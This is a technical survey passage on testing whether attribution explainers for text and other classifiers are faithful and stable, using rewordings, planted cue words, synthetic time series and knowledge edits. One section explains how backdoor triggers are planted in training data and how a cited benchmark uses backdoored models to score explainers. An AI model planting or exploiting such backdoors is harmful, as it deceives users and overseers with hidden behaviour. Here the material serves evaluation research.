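Ju and colleagues object to the inference behind all these tests. An attribution may change because the model reached the same label in a different way, in which case a faithful explanation should change too. The unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, since a two-label classifier would repeat its prediction half the time even if its reasoning were random. Small edits can change a model's label, so they can presumably also change its reasoning while the label stays the same.

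To show that this happens, they needed a model whose reasons they could observe without an explainer. They trained a two-stage model in which the first stage selects some of the words and the second predicts the label from those words alone. On film-review sentences (SST-2), the first stage selected about 20% of the words, and the model was 85.6% accurate. On sentence pairs (MNLI), it selected about 40%, and accuracy was about 66%.

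Ju's team then searched for synonym replacements that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. They used F1 to measure the overlap between the old and new selections, counting each synonym as a match for the word it replaced.

| Words replaced | Overlap, SST-2 | Overlap, MNLI (two test sets) | SST-2 sentences with no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.43 and 0.52 | 31.8% |
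| 20% | 0.18 | 0.37 and 0.43 | 50.5% |

For half of the SST-2 sentences, replacing a fifth of the words was enough to make the second stage predict the same label from entirely different words. An accurate explanation of that stage would have changed completely, and a stability test would have penalized the explainer for that change.

The experiment shows that the confound is possible, but not that it is common. The rewordings were worst cases, like those in the studies that Ju and colleagues criticise. SST-2 sentences have only about 20 tokens, so a selection is about four words, and several different sets of four may each be enough to predict the label. An ordinary BERT classifier can use every word at once and may shift less abruptly. The results therefore leave open whether the explainer or the model caused the changes in the earlier studies.

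The same ambiguity arises even when the text does not change. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random initial weights of their final layers. Each pair agreed on the vast majority of predictions. On texts where they agreed, the Jaccard index for the top quarter of tokens averaged only 0.56 for integrated gradients and 0.68 for plain gradients. Classifiers can predict the same labels while relying on different words, but Zafar and colleagues treat each pair as functionally equivalent and the difference as a failure of the explainers.

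### Comparing the explanation with the model's internal changes

One control is to measure how much the model itself has changed. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should differ wherever the model behaves differently. Their measure is

relative instability = the largest value, over edits, of (relative change in explanation / relative change in the model's internal activations)

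If a rewording changes the explanation by 40% and the activations by 5%, the ratio of the two changes is 8, which suggests a fault in the explainer. If the activations also change by 40%, the ratio is 1, and the explanation may have changed only because the model's processing did. When the tester cannot see the activations, the ratio can use the change in the model's raw output scores instead.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the measure on tables of credit, bail and income data, where they could add tiny noise to each number. Edits to words cannot be that small. Activations can also change in ways unrelated to the prediction, which would hide an explainer's failure. The ratio is therefore better for choosing which cases to examine than for proving that an explainer is reliable.

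### Results for larger language models

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports the overlap between the sets of tokens found necessary before and after a small change to the prompt. The average Jaccard index over ten prompts was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. These models are several generations old, and ten prompts are too few to rank them. A value like 0.45 also can't be interpreted without knowing the overlap between two runs on the same prompt.

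*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* reports that, after paraphrasing, its own attribution method had a rank correlation of 0.69 but an overlap of 0.86 among the top five tokens. The top five tokens were more stable than the full ranking, so a reader who looks only at the highlighted tokens would notice less change than the correlation suggests.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) studies attributions that identify which parts of a conversation led a language model to an unsafe answer. After the user's messages were paraphrased, F1 for identifying the right turns of the conversation fell from 61.9 to 46.9 (95% confidence interval for the drop: 8.9 to 21.5 points). F1 for identifying the right passages within the text fell only from 91.4 to 88.0. The test kept the original evidence labels, which assumes that the same turns were still responsible. If paraphrasing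 made a different turn decisive, a correct attribution would have lowered the score.

### What a fair stability test needs

Before running the explainer, the tester should write the rewordings and choose the similarity measure. Raters should confirm that the rewordings keep the meaning, and the tester should draw a random sample of them to estimate typical behaviour. The tester should report results for any rewordings found by search separately. When comparing explanations, the tester should match each replacement to the word it replaced.

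Explainers that use random sampling need several runs on the original text and several on each rewording. If two runs on the same text share 83% of their top words, and runs on the original and a rewording share 81%, the rewording accounts for at most a small part of the difference.

The tester should also check whether rewording changed the model's output, comparing probabilities as well as labels. A fall from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves the label unchanged but shows that the model's response has shifted. Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions and training the model to resist small edits. After such training, the test result would apply only to the newly trained model.

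When an attribution changes, the tester can delete the disputed words from both versions and measure how much the predicted probability drops. In the constructed pair, where "acting" moved into the top two, the probability of "positive" might drop as follows.

| Word deleted | Original text | Reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" or "excellent" | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| "acting" | 0.04 | 0.25 |

These results would suggest that the classifier depends more on "acting" in the reworded text, and that the explanation correctly reflected this change. If the drop for "acting" were 0.04 in both texts, the change in the explanation would more likely be due to a flaw in the explainer. The check has all the confounds of a deletion test, including a bias toward explainers that also delete words.

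The comparison should include an explainer that ignores the model, such as a dictionary of sentiment words. It would give "superb" and "excellent" the same high score in every run, so it would do very well on stability. A high stability score is therefore evidence of faithfulness only if the explainer also passes a test that depends on the model.

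## Checking the test on models whose answer is known

A tester can run the test on a model whose correct explanation is known to check whether it can tell a faithful explanation from a mere list of sentiment words.

Chan and colleagues' comparison with random scores was an early version of this idea. They called the share of pairs of explanations that a measure ranks correctly its diagnosticity. They acknowledged the paradox that nobody can guarantee one explanation is more faithful than another while people still dispute how to measure faithfulness. Random scores are very likely to be worse than a real explainer's output, but this makes the comparison easy, and a measure that passes it may still rank a convincing wrong explanation above a correct one. Chan and colleagues suggested using models simple enough to read, such as linear regression. Other researchers have given ordinary neural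 networks a known reason for their predictions.

### Planting a cue word

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in three text datasets. They invented tokens that occurred nowhere in the data, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and labelled each copy by its tokens alone. These copies enlarged each dataset by 20%. In the simplest version, one token meant "positive" and another meant "negative". In a harder version, the token determined the label only if a third token was also present, and in another the label depended on which of two tokens came first.

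They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts with planted cues, the BERT classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average. The correct explanation of a prediction on a text with planted cues therefore had to rank the cue tokens highest.

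The table shows the share of cue tokens that each explainer ranked at the top for BERT on short film reviews. A gradient explainer produces a list of numbers for each token, and the first two rows differ only in how the explainer turns this list into one score.

| Explainer | One cue | Cue in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, length of the list | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradients, mean of the list | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
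| LIME, unknown token as replacement | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME, mask token as replacement | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask reference | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

LIME's result for the cue in context was 0.88 with the unknown token as the replacement and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask did worse because it never appeared in BERT's training on the task, whereas the unknown token did.

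The cues were used to compare explainers, but a tester can also use the same models to check a perturbation test. The tester ranks the explainers by how many cue tokens they find, ranks them again by comprehensiveness or AOPC, and compares the two rankings.

### What three operators would report

Suppose a tester adds the invented word "velk" to some film reviews and "mirt" to others, then labels every "velk" review "positive" and every "mirt" review "negative", whatever the reviewer thought. The tester trains a classifier on these reviews and ordinary ones, so the classifier learns to follow the invented word when there is one and otherwise to judge by sentiment.

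The classifier gives "The velk film is dreadful" a 0.98 probability of being positive, and "The velk film is superb" 0.99. The table shows how much that probability drops when the tester edits one word.

| Review | Word edited | Deletion | Mask | Fluent replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The velk film is dreadful" | velk | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| "The velk film is dreadful" | dreadful | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
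| "The velk film is superb" | velk | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| "The velk film is superb" | superb | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A reader would say that "dreadful" expresses the opinion in the first review, but the classifier depends on "velk". The explanation that names the cue does better under all three operators. Deletion works especially well because it restores a natural sentence, "The film is dreadful", which the classifier scores at 0.03. Masking lowers the score by less than a third as much as deletion does, because this classifier has a missingness bias towards "positive" and gives the masked sentence 0.70.

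This test unfairly favors fluent replacement, because a language model would almost never produce "velk". If the cue were an ordinary word that the language model restored in 40% of draws, the average drop would be only 0.60 × 0.94 = 0.56.

The second review barely distinguishes the two explanations, because either word alone is enough for the model to predict "positive". A tester should therefore include many texts in which the planted cue contradicts the meaning.

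### Does the deletion test agree with the known answer?

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports both kinds of score for six models that make decisions about texts. Some of its planted rules have redundant cues, so any one cue is enough to trigger the rule. Leave-one-out did poorly on these rules, as it does on redundant clauses. Only 64 to 66% of its top-ranked words were true cues, compared with 97 to 99% for KernelSHAP and a related method, which remove words in many combinations.

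The deletion test put the explainers in the same order. Leave-one-out had an area under the output curve of 0.248 to 0.285, and the two better explainers had areas of 0.081 to 0.127 (smaller is better). This is good evidence that a deletion test can rank a better explanation higher even when the cues are redundant. However, the gap between the explainers was large, and the results include only cases in which the model followed the rule.

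*AttributionLab* (2023) found less agreement when it used image models designed to have known correct attributions. The tests' rankings of explainers matched the true ranking much less well when the edited images were unlike anything in the training data. A deletion test that succeeds on a planted model may therefore fail on another model that was trained less on text with missing words.

### Restoring the clean input

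A backdoor is a cue planted for a hostile purpose. An attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them a chosen label, so that the trained model returns that label whenever the trigger appears. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses backdoors in image classifiers to evaluate explainers.

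Their test needs no arbitrary replacement value, because every image with a trigger has a clean original. They run the explainer on the image with the trigger, then replace the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean version. If the explainer has found the trigger, the model's output should change from the attacker's label back to the true one. If the trigger covers only one region and the explainer selects pixels outside it, the replacement changes nothing, because the two images are identical there. A random explanation therefore can't score well just by damaging the image.

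The same procedure works for text if the planted word replaces another word. Suppose "The velk film is dreadful" was originally "The new film is dreadful". Restoring the original word at "velk" brings back a natural review, while restoring it at "dreadful" leaves the text unchanged. However, when a cue has several tokens, an explainer may find only some of them, and the partly restored text is again unlike the training data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

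They also measure separately how far the attacker's label falls and how far the true label recovers. This guards against explanations that merely find pixels the model is oddly sensitive to, since changing those might weaken the attacker's label without restoring the true one. All nine explainers they tested were better at weakening the attacker's label than at restoring the true one. These explainers were based on gradients or internal activations. The comparison left out LIME and SHAP, partly because they require a lot of computation, so it can't show whether explainers that perturb the input would do as well here as they do on deletion tests.

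### When the two kinds of score disagree

Perturbation scores can differ greatly between classes on real time series, but real data cannot show whether the explanations or the test caused the difference. Baer, Grau and colleagues built artificial data to find out (*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, 2025).

Each series had 150 time steps of random noise, with a pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a constant shift, a pulse, a wave or a rising trend. Each kind of pattern was used in two datasets, one where the two classes differed only in the pattern's strength (1 or 2) and one where they differed only in its length (30 or 60 steps), which gave eight datasets. Two kinds of neural network learned to separate the classes, nearly always with over 90% accuracy. Three explainers scored the time steps.

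Baer and colleagues gave each explanation two scores. The ground-truth score measured how well the attribution ranked the steps inside the pattern above the rest, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The perturbation score was the same gap between two removal orders that they had measured on real data, with zeros or noise replacing the removed steps.

In seven of the eight datasets, the ground-truth score was higher on average for the class with the stronger or longer pattern. The perturbation score was higher for the other class in six of the eight. For individual series, the average correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

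They conclude that a simple difference in strength or length is enough to produce class-dependent scores. Since the ground-truth scores also differed by class, they infer that the explainers really perform differently on the two classes. They attribute the contradiction to the two evaluations measuring different things, because one checks whether an attribution finds the pattern and the other checks how sensitive the model is to the removed steps.

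The detailed results suggest that the network matters as well. They are the scores of an explainer that removes features, on waves of different strengths, when the perturbation test uses zeros as the replacement.

| Network | Ground truth, weak wave | Ground truth, strong wave | Perturbation, weak wave | Perturbation, strong wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| InceptionTime | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |

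Both networks classified at least 99.7% of these series correctly, and the explainer found the strong wave more easily in both. But for ResNet alone, the perturbation score favoured the weak class. On the other datasets, the score favoured the weaker or shorter class almost everywhere for ResNet, but the stronger or longer class on most of them for InceptionTime. Missingness bias could explain this. If blanked steps push ResNet towards the "strong" label, its "strong" predictions will stay the same after almost any removal, while its "weak" ones will change easily.

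The ground truth is also open to question, because it records where the researchers put the pattern, and the network may have used other steps. Baer and colleagues point out that a network may recognise a constant shift from its edges alone. In the datasets with patterns of different lengths, the noise next to a short pattern shows that the pattern has ended, but this noise is outside the marked steps. A faithful explanation might highlight it and score worse against the ground truth as a result. The contradiction is therefore a reason to distrust average perturbation scores, but it doesn't prove that the perturbation score was the wrong one in every case.

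### Editing what a language model knows

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied diagnosticity to explanations that language models write in sentences. It replaced the random explanations in Chan's design with sensible explanations that belong to a different model.

For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version of a language model was told that she is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. In the main experiments, the new fact was part of the prompt. Both versions should answer "no", but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A measure passes on a pair if it gives the faithful explanation a higher score. A tie counts as half, so random scoring would get 50%.

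Four of the measures are also perturbation tests, but they edit the model's written reasoning instead of its input. One cuts the reasoning short (early answering), one replaces it with dots (filler tokens), one inserts mistakes, and one paraphrases it. Each then records how much the probability of the answer changes. CC-SHAP compares the input tokens that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. Simulatability checks whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each measure ranked correctly, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B.

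| Measure | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 82.8, 89.3 | 63.0, 84.3 | 68.2, 58.5 |
| Early answering | 75.6, 83.8 | 56.6, 72.4 | 46.8, 43.5 |
| Adding mistakes | 53.4, 42.7 | 61.4, 57.9 | 54.2, 40.2 |
| Paraphrasing | 55.6, 52.5 | 42.5, 38.5 | 44.8, 52.5 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 55.9, 59.8 | 53.9, 50.6 | 44.2, 48.8 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 55.4, 54.0 | 55.1, 46.6 | 43.8, 65.8 |
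| Simulatability | 50.1, 50.7 | 49.9, 50.0 | 50.2, 51.2 |

Filler tokens did best overall, and most of the others were close to chance. The table leaves out a fourth task, on analogies between cities and countries, because the edits there were unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the two explanations. The faithful one was more probable in almost all the fact-checking pairs, but in fewer than half of the analogy pairs.

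Two of their further results are relevant to tests of token attributions. Measures that recorded only whether the answer changed did much worse than those that recorded the change in probability (50.0% against 82.8% for filler tokens with Qwen on fact-checking). The form of the edit also mattered. The standard filler-token edit replaces every character of the reasoning with three dots, which produces a very long and strange text. Replacing the whole explanation with a single group of three filler tokens made the measure more accurate on every task except counting, where it made little difference.

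In that short version, three dots replace either explanation, so the two edited inputs are identical. The measure therefore ranks higher whichever explanation made the model more confident in its answer before the edit. This will often be the explanation that agrees with the fact in the prompt rather than the one that contradicts it. The measure may thus get a good result by detecting this agreement, which is useful, without detecting whether the model reasoned from the fact. The ranking in the table also gives no evidence about comprehensiveness or sufficiency, which are measures for judging token scores.

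### Does success on planted cues carry over?

The model may not depend only on the cue. A review with a planted "positive" label may also contain praise, and near-perfect accuracy shows that the cue decides the label but doesn't rule out other words affecting the probability. Bastings and colleagues repeated their experiments on texts where the planted label always contradicted the original one and got very similar results, so it is hard to argue that the rest of the text produced them. The comparison also assumes only that the cue matters more than any other word, so the measured drop for other words need not be zero.

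A more serious objection is that planted cues are simpler than natural evidence. The film-review experiments support this. One explainer, which multiplies gradients by the input, found all the single-token cues in an older recurrent network. When the cue also depended on context, it found only 35% of the cue tokens in long reviews. An explainer or a test that handles one decisive word may fail when the evidence is many weak hints or an ironic tone.

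Some natural evidence is about as simple as a planted cue, though. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT sentiment classifiers largely ignored the review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The message headers in the newsgroup example were a similar shortcut. Planted cues are a realistic trial for people who use explanations to find such shortcuts. For other uses, the tester can plant harder rules that involve redundant cues, word order or context, and find where the test starts to fail.

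Results can fail to carry over from one model to another. Scoring each token by the length of its gradient vector found at least 87% of the cue tokens in BERT on every dataset, but only about half of them in the recurrent network on six of the nine datasets. These figures come from a single training run per model. A cue that seems harder to find to a person may not be harder for an explainer. In the backdoor experiments, making the trigger more visible did not help explainers find it.

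The best check uses a model with a planted cue that otherwise resembles the real classifier as closely as possible, with the same architecture, similar texts and the same exposure to masks or missing words during training. If a test scores explanations that miss the cue above those that find it, the tester has good reason not to use that test on the real classifier. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only the kinds of cue the tester thought to plant.

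The tester can also check the real classifier without retraining it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which studies features inside a language model, inserts sentiment words into texts and checks that the measured output moves in the expected direction. It treats this as a precondition for any claim about faithfulness. If adding "dreadful" to a neutral review doesn't lower the probability of "positive", either the classifier ignores the word or the probability is a poor output to measure, and the tester should find out which before deleting anything.
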